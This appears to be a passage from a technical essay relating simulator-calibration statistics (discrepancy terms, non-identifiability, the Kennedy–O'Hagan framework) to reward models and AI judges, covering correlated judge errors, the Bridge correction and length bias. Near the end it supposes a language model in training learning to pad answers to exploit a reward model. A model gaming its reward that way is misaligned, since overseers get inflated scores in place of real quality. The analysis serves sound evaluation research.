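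These assumptions are hard to meet, and anchors that share the panel's errors make it look better than it is. Suppose each anchor has half of the panel's error plus its own independent noise. Each gap then contains only half of ε̄, and the average product is a quarter of the true variance, 0.156 instead of 0.625. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate AI judge, rather than two closely related language models.

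The correction also depends on which judgment the anchors measure. If both anchors are fresh samples of ordinary ratings, each is an unbiased measurement of h, not q. The correction would then cover training variation and shared model error but none of the rating discrepancy.

A small amount of outside information during training can help a lot. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in 10% of the judging prompts for the model that judged its own answers, its accuracy no longer collapsed. With the correct answer in only 1% of the prompts, accuracy declined slightly. This worked on problems with a single numerical answer, and it is unclear what the equivalent of a correct answer would be for advice or an essay.

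### Audits of real panels

Afrin and Shihab applied their formulas to five openly available reward models from three families. For a panel of four that included all three families, the effective number of judges was 1.56 when one language model wrote the answers and 1.49 when another did. If all the judges had equal error variance, those figures would imply an average correlation of 0.52 to 0.56 between their errors. They also cite Kohli's finding that nine leading AI judges from seven families were equivalent to about two independent votes. Climate models that share components are likewise not independent.

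The figure of 1.5 may be too low because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against a single additional reward model, and noise in that model would have looked like error shared by the whole panel.

Another of their audits avoids this problem by using school mathematics, where a program can check each answer. They tested all 31 panels that the five reward models can form, with up to 32 candidate answers per problem. The full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overstated the quality of its choices less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average at finding correct answers. However, the language model that wrote the answers was tiny and got only 3% of them right, which left few chances to detect a difference.

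The two-anchor correction has had no real test on open-ended prompts, where reward models are most needed. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one model scored higher tended to get lower scores from the other. At least one of the models must be a poor measure of quality on those prompts, and the scores can't show which.

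Afrin and Shihab also derived a certificate, an upper limit on the panel's error that holds with a stated probability even after a search through many answers. They calculated it for 855 combinations of panel, averaging method and number of candidates, using 80 pairs of answers to estimate the error variance. The typical estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for having only 80 pairs was 0.61. Every limit was the maximum possible on the scale, so the certificate was valid but uninformative. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs, all with trustworthy anchors.

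### Internal and external discrepancy

Statisticians who work with simulators draw a similar distinction between errors they can investigate from inside a model and errors they can't. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, call the first kind internal discrepancy and the second external discrepancy. Modellers can assess internal discrepancy by experimenting on the simulator itself, for example by relaxing a simplification and seeing how much the output changes. External discrepancy includes processes that nobody knew to model and anything that modellers could have tested but had no time for.

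The procedure for internal discrepancy runs as follows.

1. Choose a parameter setting θ and run the simulator as usual.
2. Choose k perturbations of features that are normally fixed. Their size should reflect how uncertain the modeller is about each feature.
3. Run the simulator at θ with each perturbation. Record the difference between the usual output and the average perturbed output, which is the bias, and the variance of the perturbed outputs.
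4. Repeat at other parameter settings. If the results are similar, use their average. Otherwise, build emulators that predict the bias and variance at any setting.
5. Add this bias and variance to the simulator's predictions, then add a separate term for external discrepancy.

Goldstein and colleagues demonstrate it on a simple model of predators and prey whose populations rise and fall in cycles. The standard version fixes the starting populations at 2,000 prey and 800 predators and keeps the birth, death and hunting rates constant. They varied the starting populations in 50 runs, let the rates drift with the seasons in another 50, and did both in 200 more. The starting populations were the main source of uncertainty at first, but the drifting rates sometimes contributed more later.

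The runs also showed how the simulator's errors at different times were correlated. Its error at the first population peak partly predicted its error at the second, and Goldstein and colleagues used this to improve the forecast. For external discrepancy, they assumed 2% of the output.

### Which experiments on a reward model are internal?

If we treat the reward model as the simulator, the types of experiment that Goldstein and colleagues list have fairly natural counterparts. Several of the reward model experiments in these studies fit those types, though none of the studies describes them that way.

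| Experiment on a simulator | Counterpart for a reward model | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vary something normally fixed | Change the pretrained model | Eisenstein and colleagues; *RewardUQ* |
| Give subgroups their own parameters | Fit separate reward models to groups of raters or topics | None of the studies above |
| Add noise to the simulated state | Switch off random parts of the network | *RewardUQ* |
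| Use a more accurate solver | Use a larger network | Eisenstein and colleagues; *RewardUQ* |
| Vary starting conditions or outside influences | Change the fine-tuning seed or resample the labels | Banerjee and Gopalan; Gleave and Irving |

Developers can reword an AI judge's grading instructions or reverse the order of the two answers. Eisenstein and colleagues ran PaLM 2 on both orders because AI judges can favour an answer for its position.

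A standard ensemble covers only one or two rows of the table. The full procedure would show which choices move the scores most, and it would measure bias as well as spread. For example, if larger networks consistently scored long answers lower than the standard reward model did, the difference would appear as bias. Perturbation sizes need more thought than they do for a random seed, because there is no natural distribution of alternative pretrained models or grading instructions.

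In this mapping, comparing scores with doctors' judgments, checked answers or new ratings is not an internal experiment, because the evidence comes from outside the reward model. In the other mapping, human rating is treated as the simulator, so an internal experiment would vary the rating procedure. Developers could give some raters twice as long, or access to a search engine, and record how much the ratings change. This would reveal part of the rating discrepancy that retraining cannot reveal.

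Every kind of retraining experiment produces only more scores, so Afrin and Shihab's proof applies to all of them. An error that persists through every perturbation remains part of the external discrepancy, and someone has to estimate its size from other evidence. Goldstein and colleagues could set theirs at 2% because they had invented the system themselves. The developers of a helpfulness reward model would have had much less evidence. Lists were equally common among the preferred and rejected answers in their data, so nothing in the data suggested a need to allow for an error about lists.

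## The simple machine: why discrepancy and parameters are confounded

In the invented Tomsk calculation, two different amounts of escaped material led to nearly the same prediction, because the discrepancy compensated for the difference. This matters to someone who wants to know how much material escaped, but not to someone who only wants a map of the fallout. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, study the problem with an example simple enough to check by hand.

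A machine turns effort x into work. Its simulator is a straight line, η(x, β) = βx, where β is the rate at which the machine would convert effort into work if nothing were lost. The true value of β is 0.65. Friction causes losses that grow with effort, so the real output is

ζ(x) = 0.65x/(1 + x/20).

At x = 4 the simulator with the correct β gives 2.60, but the real machine produces only 2.17. Even so, β has a clear meaning in the real system as the slope of the real curve at x = 0, where the losses vanish.

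### More data, more confidence in a wrong value

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2014) first fits the line without a discrepancy term, treating every gap between the line and the measurements as noise. The table gives the estimates of β, with standard deviations in brackets, for measurements spread evenly over three ranges of effort.

| Measurements | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
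|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the true value of 0.65 is 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and almost 7 with 91 measurements. With unlimited data, the analyst would be certain that the value is 0.565.

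The limit follows from the least-squares formula for a slope through the origin, Σxz/Σx², where x is the effort and z is the measured output. Without noise, z equals x times the machine's efficiency at that effort, 0.65/(1 + x/20), so the slope is an average of the efficiencies weighted by x². Over the middle range, these weights centre on about x = 3, where the efficiency is 0.65/1.15 = 0.565. The efficiency is below 0.65 at every positive effort, so with enough data the estimate always ends up too low.

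The limits also differ between columns, which makes prediction outside the measured range unreliable. A slope of 0.571, fitted to data up to x = 4, predicts 3.43 at x = 6, where the real output is 3.00. The true β of 0.65 gives an even worse prediction of 3.90. When a simulator is wrong, the true value of a parameter may not be the best one for prediction.

O'Hagan's second example has two parameters. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator gives its temperature at time t as θ₁t exp(−θ₂t), and the real curve is 10t(1 + t²/10)^(−1.5). With 91 measurements between t = 0.4 and t = 4, the estimate of the cooling parameter θ₂ is 0.401, close to the true 0.413, but the estimate of the initial heating rate θ₁ is 12.77 (standard deviation 0.19), and the true value is 10. With measurements only between t = 0.1 and t = 1, the estimate of the heating rate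 improves to 10.57, but the estimate of the cooling parameter falls to 0.159 and the predicted peak temperature is 19.4 instead of the true 12.2.

The "true" cooling parameter is partly a convention. Real cooling in this example isn't exponential, so no number in the real curve corresponds exactly to θ₂. O'Hagan had to choose a definition and based it on the slope of the logarithm of the real curve at its point of inflection.

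### What a discrepancy term improves

O'Hagan next adds a discrepancy to the simple machine,

z = βx + δ(x) + e,

and gives δ a Gaussian process prior with mean zero. The posterior distribution of β becomes much wider, and more data no longer make the analyst surer of a wrong value. But the distribution still misses 0.65, and extra measurements don't make it more precise.

Prediction within the range of the data improves much more. At x = 1.5, the predictions are accurate and improve with more measurements. In *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, Tuo and Wu (2017) prove more generally that, for a fast simulator and a common family of covariance functions, predictions converge to the real process even when the estimated parameters are unreasonable. Collins and colleagues report that many statisticians still regard the Kennedy–O'Hagan framework as the gold standard for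 interpolation.

The measurements stop at x = 4, and adding more in that range doesn't improve the prediction at x = 6. O'Hagan finds the prediction still acceptable there but increasingly poor at higher efforts. Because the Gaussian process has a mean of zero, the estimated discrepancy returns to zero far from the data, and the prediction returns to βx with whatever β the calibration produced.

### The proof of non-identifiability

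The proof takes one line. For any θ, set

δ(x) = ζ(x) − η(x, θ), and then η(x, θ) + δ(x) = ζ(x) for every x.

Any value of θ can therefore fit reality perfectly if paired with the right discrepancy, and even unlimited measurements would determine only the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy. For the same kind of algebraic reason, we can't recover the judges' shared error from a panel's scores.

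For the simple machine, here are the discrepancies that three values of β need:

| β | δ at x = 2 | δ at x = 4 | δ at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.18 | +0.17 | 0.00 |
| 0.57 | +0.04 | −0.11 | −0.42 |
| 0.65 | −0.12 | −0.43 | −0.90 |

Measurements up to x = 4 can't rule out any of the three rows. An analyst has to choose between them using prior beliefs. If the covariance settings of δ and the noise variance λ are fixed, the posterior distribution is

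π(θ | z) ∝ π(θ) exp[−½(z − η_θ)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹(z − η_θ)],

where z and η_θ list the measurements and the simulator's outputs for θ, and K and I are as in the Gaussian process formulas used for Tomsk. Only two ingredients can favour one θ over another that fits equally well. They are the prior π(θ) and the prior for δ.

The prior for δ in the simple machine favours small discrepancies. In the table, the discrepancies at x = 2 and x = 4 are much smaller with β = 0.57 than with the true value of 0.65, so the posterior leans towards the wrong value.

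The details of the discrepancy's prior matter too. Suppose β has a flat prior and two noiseless measurements give the real outputs at x = 2 and x = 4. If the analyst assumes the discrepancies at these points are uncorrelated, the most probable β is 0.55. It drops to 0.54 for a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.51 for a correlation of 0.9. A higher correlation makes it more plausible that the model is off by a similar amount at both points, so the estimate depends more on the difference between the two outputs.

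Even a large dataset doesn't remove this influence, according to theory that Sung and Tuo review. With the covariance settings held fixed, the most probable θ converges to a value that depends on the prior for the discrepancy. Sung and Tuo also point out that Kennedy and O'Hagan warned in their original paper against interpreting calibrated parameters as true physical values.

### What engineers know about friction

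Priors can also contain real knowledge. An engineer would expect friction to cost nothing when the machine is idle, very little at low effort, and progressively more after that. O'Hagan expresses this as four constraints on the Gaussian process:

- δ(0) = 0
- δ′(0) = 0
- δ′(0.5) < 0
- δ′(1.5) < 0.

Differentiating ζ(x) = βx + δ(x) gives ζ′(x) = β + δ′(x). If δ′(0) is zero, β must equal the slope of the real curve ζ at the origin. That slope depends only on the machine, so β becomes identifiable in principle.

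Noisy measurements give only a rough estimate of the slope at the edge of the data, and the inequalities add information further inside the data's range. The constraint δ′(0.5) < 0 means that β must exceed the real slope at x = 0.5, which is 0.65/1.025² = 0.619. An analyst who knew the real curve near that point could therefore rule out any β below 0.619, including 0.565.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan conclude that only realistic priors of this sort recover the true parameter. A mistaken constraint would influence the estimate just as much. If the machine also lost 5% of its output from the first unit of effort, the real slope at the origin would be about 0.62. An analyst who assumed δ′(0) = 0 would then estimate the parameter at close to 0.62, and more data would again increase confidence in a wrong value.

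Extrapolation requires even more knowledge. The four constraints describe the discrepancy between x = 0 and x = 1.5 but leave it largely unconstrained at x = 6. O'Hagan says that getting good prior knowledge of δ outside the range of the data is seriously challenging.

### Remedies and their targets

Statisticians have proposed several other ways to separate θ from δ. Some make the problem solvable by changing what θ means. The values below follow from the simple machine's formula, with measurements spread evenly up to x = 4.

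| Remedy | Value of β it aims at | Does it recover 0.65? |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic constraints on δ | 0.65 | Yes, if the constraints are true |
| Least-squares distance | 0.565 | No, it redefines β |
| Orthogonal discrepancy | 0.565 | No, it uses the same new definition |
| Fixed average discrepancy | 0.575 if the average is set to 0 | Only if the analyst knows the true average, −0.15 |
| Several outputs with shared parameters | Depends on the priors for the discrepancies | Sometimes |
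| Modular fitting | 0.565 if a least-squares fit comes first | No |

Informative priors are the most direct remedy. Collins and colleagues say that the prior must constrain at least one of θ and δ well. O'Hagan observes that people calibrate a simulator precisely when they don't know enough about θ, so in practice the prior usually has to constrain δ. This requires expert knowledge that the measurements can't fully check.

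Tuo and Wu took a different approach in earlier papers from 2015 and 2016. They define the target as the parameter that brings the simulator closest to reality on average:

θ* = the θ that minimises ∫(ζ(x) − η(x, θ))² dx.

If only one value of θ gives the smallest distance, this θ* is identifiable, because it depends only on ζ and η. The method first smooths the measurements to estimate ζ without using the simulator, then finds the θ that brings the simulator closest to the smoothed curve. *Bayesian Projected Calibration of Computer Models* (Xie and Xu, 2018) notes that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n measurements and that, in large samples, no method can be more precise. The paper also provides a Bayesian version, which draws many plausible versions of the real curve from a Gaussian process and finds the best θ for each. The spread of these θ values measures the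 uncertainty.

Sung and Tuo compare the two-step and Kennedy–O'Hagan methods on a made-up problem with 31 noisy measurements and a target of −0.179. The two-step estimate was −0.184, and the Kennedy–O'Hagan estimate was −0.082.

The first step has a drawback when data are scarce, because it estimates the real curve without using the simulator. At Tomsk, interpolating 10 measurements alone gave much larger errors than combining them with the plume model. The target also changes with the range of conditions, from 0.605 to 0.565 to 0.529 in the simple machine. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, consider the definition perfect for a tuning parameter, which people adjust only to improve the fit, but usually unsuitable for one with a physical meaning.

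Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, keeps the Kennedy–O'Hagan procedure but changes the prior for δ. If θ minimises the squared distance above and isn't at the edge of its allowed range, the derivative of that distance with respect to θ must be zero. Differentiating gives

∫ g(x) δ(x) dx = 0, where g(x) = ∂η(x, θ)/∂θ.

The discrepancy must be orthogonal to the simulator's gradient, meaning that no small change in θ could absorb any of it. An ordinary Gaussian process ignores this condition. Plumlee imposes it by replacing the covariance function k with

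k_θ(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − w(x)w(x′)/W,

where w(x) = ∫ g(s)k(x, s) ds and W = ∬ g(s)g(t)k(s, t) ds dt. (This is the version for one parameter.) The subtracted term is what remains of the standard Gaussian process formula after "observing" that the integral of gδ is zero.

In the simple machine g(x) = x, so the condition is ∫xδ(x) dx = 0. But at the true β, the discrepancy is −0.65x²/(20 + x), which is negative at every positive effort. The orthogonal prior therefore excludes the true combination of β and δ.

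Plumlee's example of a falling ball shows the same trade-off. The simulator leaves out air resistance, the true initial velocity is −1 and the true gravity is 10. Over the first second, a velocity of −1.5 and a gravity of 6 fit the ball's path better than the true values do. With the original prior, the calibrated paths remain widely scattered even when the measurements are very precise. With the orthogonal prior, they settle close to the real path, but the fitted gravity would mislead anyone who wanted to measure the real value. Plumlee acknowledges this and treats θ as dependent on reality, the simulator and the chosen measure of error. In another example, the best slope is about 3.6 if error is measured on outputs alone, and about 3.2 if their rates of change are also included.

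The orthogonal prior also takes more computation. It requires the simulator's gradient, and its integrals are usually approximated with N extra points, which raises the number of covariance evaluations for n measurements from about n²/2 to (n + N)²/2. With 100 measurements and 1,000 extra points, that is 605,000 evaluations instead of 5,000.

Li and Xiong do aim for the physical value. They split the total gap between reality and the simulator into two parts,

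δ(x, θ) = a(x) + b(x)(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the physical value, a(x) is the error that remains at θ₀, and the second term is the error from using the wrong θ. This split is still not identifiable, so they require the analyst to fix the average of a(x) in advance, with zero as the default. For the simple machine, zero gives β = 0.575. To get 0.65, the analyst would have to know that friction reduces the output by 0.15 on average.

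Li and Xiong also allow the analyst to apply the condition only where the simulator is most trustworthy. Setting the average to zero over efforts below 0.5 would give 0.639, much closer to the truth. But this requires knowing that friction hardly matters at low effort, as O'Hagan's constraints do.

Measuring several outputs that depend on the same parameters can also help considerably, according to work that Sung and Tuo cite. The model for output number j is

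z_j(x) = η_j(x, θ) + δ_j(x) + e_j.

Suppose the discrepancy for the first output can be small only when θ is between 0.50 and 0.66, and for the second only when θ is between 0.63 and 0.80. Both can be small only when θ is between 0.63 and 0.66. But the proof of non-identifiability still applies to each output, so narrowing the range this way depends on assuming that the discrepancies are small or related in a known way. If one missing process biases both outputs in the same direction, the two ranges may overlap at a wrong value of θ. The analyst also has to measure, and perhaps emulate, every additional output.

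Modular inference estimates the parts of the model in separate stages. Liu, Bayarri and Berger's remedy is to fit the emulator to simulator runs alone, but this can't separate θ from δ, because the proof applies even to a perfect emulator. Another form estimates θ by least squares and then fits a smooth δ to the remaining errors. This gives a unique answer, but the answer depends on the order of the stages, because θ is chosen to reduce the error as much as possible before δ is fitted. The analyst must also carry the uncertainty from the first stage into the second, for example by repeating the whole procedure on resampled data.

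### What is θ in a reward model?

These statisticians don't discuss reward models, so applying their results here is an inference. Unlike the source term at Tomsk, a reward model's weights don't correspond to anything in the world, and many different settings of them produce identical scores. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output. The weights therefore have no true value θ, so a remedy meant to recover one doesn't help here.

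Plumlee's definition carries over better, because it doesn't need a true value. The best weights are those that minimise a chosen measure of error over a chosen collection of prompts and answers. Ordinary reward model training does roughly this, using the Bradley–Terry loss instead of squared distance. But the best weights then depend on the collection. The best slope for the simple machine was 0.605 at low efforts and 0.529 at high ones. Likewise, the best weights for answers written before reinforcement learning may differ from those for answers written after it.

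A reward model flexible enough to fit human ratings could also fit most of what the discrepancy δ is supposed to represent. If developers trained both on the same ratings, the division between them would depend on choices such as the size of each network and how strongly training penalises large weights. It would be safer to train the reward model first, freeze it, and then fit δ to the gap between its scores and a separate set of judgments. δ then has a definite meaning as the error of that model relative to those judgments. The mogp-emulator documentation similarly treats a simulator's discrepancy as a useful modelling tool with no "true" value of its own.

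Some parameters in reward modelling do seem to have a meaning, such as the weights in a rubric. Suppose raters give an answer 0.6 points for each unit of thoroughness T and 0.3 for each unit of length L, so that h = 0.6T + 0.3L. The developer wants a judgment that gives no credit for length, q = 0.6T. In the answers collected so far, L = T, so every rating equals 0.9T. The developer fits h = θT + δ, where δ is the discrepancy. A weight of 0.9 with no discrepancy fits perfectly, and so does a weight of 0.6 with a discrepancy of 0.3T. Least squares would choose 0.9, and the developer might wrongly conclude that people give 0.9 points for each unit of thoroughness.

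By collecting ratings of short, thorough answers and long, empty ones, the developer could separate 0.6 from 0.3. The developer still couldn't tell whether the preference for length is a mistake, because ratings alone determine h and not q. This is a general problem when inferring what people want from fallible choices. Solving it requires either an assumption about how raters go wrong or judgments from a better source.

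### When only prediction matters

O'Hagan distinguishes three reasons to calibrate a simulator. Two of them, learning physical parameters and predicting outside the range of the data, require careful thought about the discrepancy. The third is predicting within that range, where the discrepancy is important but easy to deal with.

Using a reward model to choose between answers much like those people have rated is the easy case. Developers need accurate scores, but it doesn't matter how much of each score comes from the network and how much from a correction.

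The division matters more when developers have to decide what to fix, because more ordinary ratings can't reduce the rating discrepancy.

Reinforcement learning is closer to predicting at x = 6. In the invented example, a reward model that scores answers as 0.9T and one that scores them as 0.9L agree on every rated answer. Suppose a language model in training learns to pad its answers until T = 1 and L = 5. The first reward model then gives 0.9 and the second gives 4.5, while raters would give 2.1 and the target judgment is 0.6. Even a few ratings of padded answers would show which reward model is closer to the raters, but more ratings of ordinary answers would not, just as more measurements below x = 4 don't improve predictions at x = 6.

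## Bridge: fitting an explicit discrepancy between AI judges and people

Length is also a problem for real reward models and AI judges, and several methods explicitly correct for it. Bridge, from *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is the closest to the Tomsk equation. It models the difference between an AI judge's ratings and people's as a function of measured features of the response.

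Bridge assumes that every response has a hidden score Z, which determines how people tend to rate it. The judge has a hidden score of its own, S, given by

S = βZ + γᵀX.

Here X lists measured features such as length or the amount of bold text, γ lists a coefficient for each feature, and β is a scale factor. A negative coefficient for length means the judge scores a long response lower than a short one that people like equally well.

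The function σ from the Bradley–Terry model turns hidden scores into ratings. The probability that people give a rating of k or lower is σ(α_k − Z), where α_k is the boundary between rating k and the next one up. The judge has its own boundaries. When people compare two responses, the possible ratings are "first wins", "tie" and "second wins". Z is then the second response's lead in hidden score, and X lists the differences in features.

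Solving for Z gives

Z = S/β − γᵀX/β.

This has the same form as the Tomsk equation, z = ρη + δ + e. The judge's score S takes the place of the simulator η, the scale factor ρ is 1/β, and the discrepancy δ is −γᵀX/β. The noise e corresponds to the random variation in people's ratings around Z. Maia Polo and colleagues don't draw this comparison, so the match is an inference.

The match is incomplete because δ at Tomsk could be any smooth function of location, while in Bridge it is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. The judge in Bridge is also fixed before the fitting starts, so there is no θ to calibrate. This avoids the confounding between parameters and discrepancy that affected the simple machine.

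### Fitting the hidden scores

Neither hidden score appears in the data, so the fitting takes several steps.

1. Find the probability that the judge gives each possible rating. Some language models report these probabilities directly. With others, Maia Polo and colleagues asked for written reasoning followed by a rating, repeated this 50 times and counted the ratings.
2. Convert the probabilities into S. With only two possible ratings, S is the log odds, so an 80% chance of the higher rating gives S = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. With more ratings, search for the scores and boundaries that best reproduce all the probabilities.
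3. Take the responses that people have also rated, and fit an ordinal logistic regression that predicts their ratings from S and X. The weight on S is 1/β, and the weights on X are −γ/β.
4. For a new response, calculate S and X and use the fitted weights to predict how people would rate it.

As an invented example, suppose β is 2 and the coefficient for length is −1, with length measured in standard deviations. A judge rates two responses equally, so S = 0, and the second is one standard deviation longer. Then Z = 0/2 + 1/2 = 0.5. With no ties and the boundary at zero, Bridge predicts that 62% of people will prefer the longer response, compared with the 50% implied by the judge's score alone.

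### What 20 to 320 labels can fix

Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, and two models built for judging, Selene-1-Mini and Prometheus-v2. All six are much weaker than the judges available in late 2026, so the sizes of the gaps may be out of date.

The human judgments came from BigGen Bench and Chatbot Arena. The part of BigGen Bench with English-language human ratings has 695 prompts from 77 tasks. For each prompt, people used a written rubric to rate responses from four language models on a five-level scale. Chatbot Arena is a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the better response. Maia Polo and colleagues used 5,000 of its single-turn queries.

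The first experiment left out the features by setting γ to zero and fitted the rest of the model to between 20 and 320 human labels. On new data, the corrected ratings were more accurate than the judges' raw ratings, with more accurate probabilities and lower cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. A plain logistic regression on the judge's probabilities also improved on the raw ratings, but Bridge clearly beat it on BigGen Bench. Putting up to 80 labelled examples in GPT-4o-mini's prompt helped only slightly.

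So few labels can be enough because this version fits only β and the boundaries, which is three numbers for Chatbot Arena and five for BigGen Bench. Moving the boundaries can also remove much of a judge's error when that error nearly always has the same sign. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for example, at least 96.9% of each judge's errors on a set of essays by English learners were scores below the human label.

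Adding the features improved predictions further, but Maia Polo and colleagues report that the biggest gains came without them. This is useful for evaluation, since rescaling is easy, but less useful for training. Dividing every score by the same positive β doesn't change which of two responses scores higher. A language model trained on the rescaled scores would therefore have the same best response to each prompt as before, and only the feature term can remove an incentive to pad responses.

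### Do judges want shorter answers than people do?

To look for systematic gaps, Maia Polo and colleagues began with 47 features. Some were simple counts, and others were a language model's ratings of qualities such as creativity. They merged features that were highly correlated and put them all on a common scale. Three had a statistically significant coefficient on Chatbot Arena, after an adjustment for running many tests at once:

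| Judge | Length | Creativity and engagement | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | +0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | +0.50 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | +0.66 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | +0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.61 | −1.10 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | +0.74 |

The length coefficients on BigGen Bench were also negative for every judge, from −0.39 to −0.83, so the judges appeared to favour shorter answers more than people did. This was a surprise, because the usual complaint is that AI judges overrate long answers.

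The paper also reports that the gaps were not statistically significant on technical queries. That is true after adjustment for multiple tests, but each length coefficient on those queries was significant before it, and the coefficients ranged from −0.60 to −2.36, about as large as on other queries. Splitting the data left too few queries to be sure. When Maia Polo and colleagues repeated the full analysis with half of the Chatbot Arena data, they recovered only 46% of the gaps they had found with all of it. The lack of significance is therefore weak evidence that judges and people agree on technical queries.

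The usual account of length bias draws heavily on *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a language model's responses with a baseline model's. Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty. They then set the length difference to zero and recalculated each model's win rate, which raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

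The level of analysis only partly explains the conflict. Maia Polo and colleagues think it is the cause, because they studied individual responses and Dubois and colleagues studied whole systems. But the regression in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* also uses individual comparisons, and only the check against Chatbot Arena is at the level of systems. A difference in judges doesn't explain the conflict, since GPT-4 Turbo, the AlpacaEval judge, also had negative length coefficients in Bridge.

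A bigger difference is that Dubois and colleagues measured whether the judge favours longer answers, while Bridge measures whether it favours them more than people do. People also favour length, and Arena, the organisation that runs Chatbot Arena, found that it was the dominant style factor in its users' votes. If the effect of an extra standard deviation of length is 0.6 for people and 0.4 for a judge, the judge is biased toward length by the first measure and toward brevity by the second.

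The judges' instructions don't fully explain the negative length coefficients. On Chatbot Arena, the prompt for the three open models included an instruction to consider whether a response was concise. The three GPT models also had negative length coefficients, even though their prompt didn't mention conciseness.

### Length, content and noise

There is a statistical reason for caution about the brevity result, which Maia Polo and colleagues don't discuss. Bridge's equation for S has no random error, so it assumes that Z and the measured features determine the judge's score completely. Suppose instead that a judge has no length bias at all but is noisy, with S = Z + u. Let Z, length and the noise u each have variance 1, and let people's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with length. Because S is an imperfect guide to Z, length helps to predict Z even when S is known. A linear regression of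 Z on both gives

Z ≈ 0.43 S + 0.29 × length.

Written as a Bridge equation, this has β = 1/0.43 = 2.33 and a length coefficient of −0.29 × 2.33 = −0.67, so an unbiased judge would appear to have a sizeable preference for brevity. Doubling the noise variance doubles the length coefficient.

With several features, noise of this kind makes all of a judge's coefficients larger by the same factor. The table roughly fits this pattern, since every judge's length coefficient is 1.5 to 1.7 times its creativity coefficient. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the similarity as a sign that the judges inherited common biases from similar training. Noise could also produce it, because the six fits share the same human votes, and so could differences in how widely the judges spread their scores. The coefficients alone can't distinguish these explanations.

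Experiments that change the length of a response and little else avoid this problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) used a language model to rewrite responses to be wordier, vaguer, more flattering, more full of jargon or more list-like. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The reward models and AI judges preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time, and the AI judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. Averaged over all five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

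All the judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) usually preferred a complete response to a truncated one, and some also preferred a padded response. On a scale where zero means no preference, three judges favoured the padded response by 0.24 to 0.44, but Claude slightly disfavoured it, at −0.12. A length correction that suits one judge could therefore make another worse.

These results can be consistent with Bridge if length reflects different things in the two kinds of data. In ordinary responses, longer answers often contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues found in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length affects AI judges mainly through the amount of information in the response. Bridge's length feature even includes the number of different words. People may reward the extra content more than AI judges do, while the judges are more tolerant of padding.

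Spoken dialogue fits this explanation less well. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which didn't rely on artificial padding, the measured bias towards longer responses was 17.3% for AI judges and 12.9% for people. Those figures don't control for other differences between the responses. *AudioJudge* (2025) comes closer to holding quality constant by using only pairs that people had rated as ties. Every audio model tested still preferred the longer response.

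The evidence on padding itself favours the usual account. The Bridge coefficient can reasonably be used to predict votes on responses like those in the dataset, but using it in a reward would be risky. A negative γ makes δ positive for long responses, so the corrected reward would add a bonus for length. In the invented example, the bonus is 0.5 per standard deviation, so a language model that learned to pad by five standard deviations would gain 2.5. Dubois and colleagues limit this extrapolation by passing the length difference through a function that levels off.

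Their benchmark also shows how easily optimisation changes the relationship between length and quality. One model's uncorrected win rate rose from 22.9% when they asked it to be concise to 64.3% when they asked it to be detailed. After the correction, its win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%.

### Missing features and curved relationships

A term such as γᵀX can only represent differences related to the features measured in X. If AI judges overrate a confident tone and X doesn't include confidence, the error stays in the scores, or the coefficient of a correlated feature absorbs some of it. That coefficient is then misleading, though it may still improve predictions as long as the two features keep occurring together.

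The fit can attribute an effect to the wrong feature even when the right one is included. Maia Polo and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to mark down responses with headers. The fitted coefficient for headers was −1.01, with a standard error of 0.71, while the coefficient for lists was −3.06, with a standard error of 0.35. The prompt may have made the judge harsher about formatting in general, so this isn't necessarily a failure of the fitting. But anyone who read the coefficients without knowing the prompt would have attributed the effect to lists.

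Maia Polo and colleagues also tested what happens when the true relationship is curved. They simulated judges with

S = βZ + γᵀX + c(γᵀX)²

and fitted the usual straight-line model. With c at 1, the average error in γ was only 0.011, where each true coefficient was 1. The error in β had grown to 0.96, almost as large as β itself, and the average error in the predicted probabilities had risen from 0.002 to 0.077.

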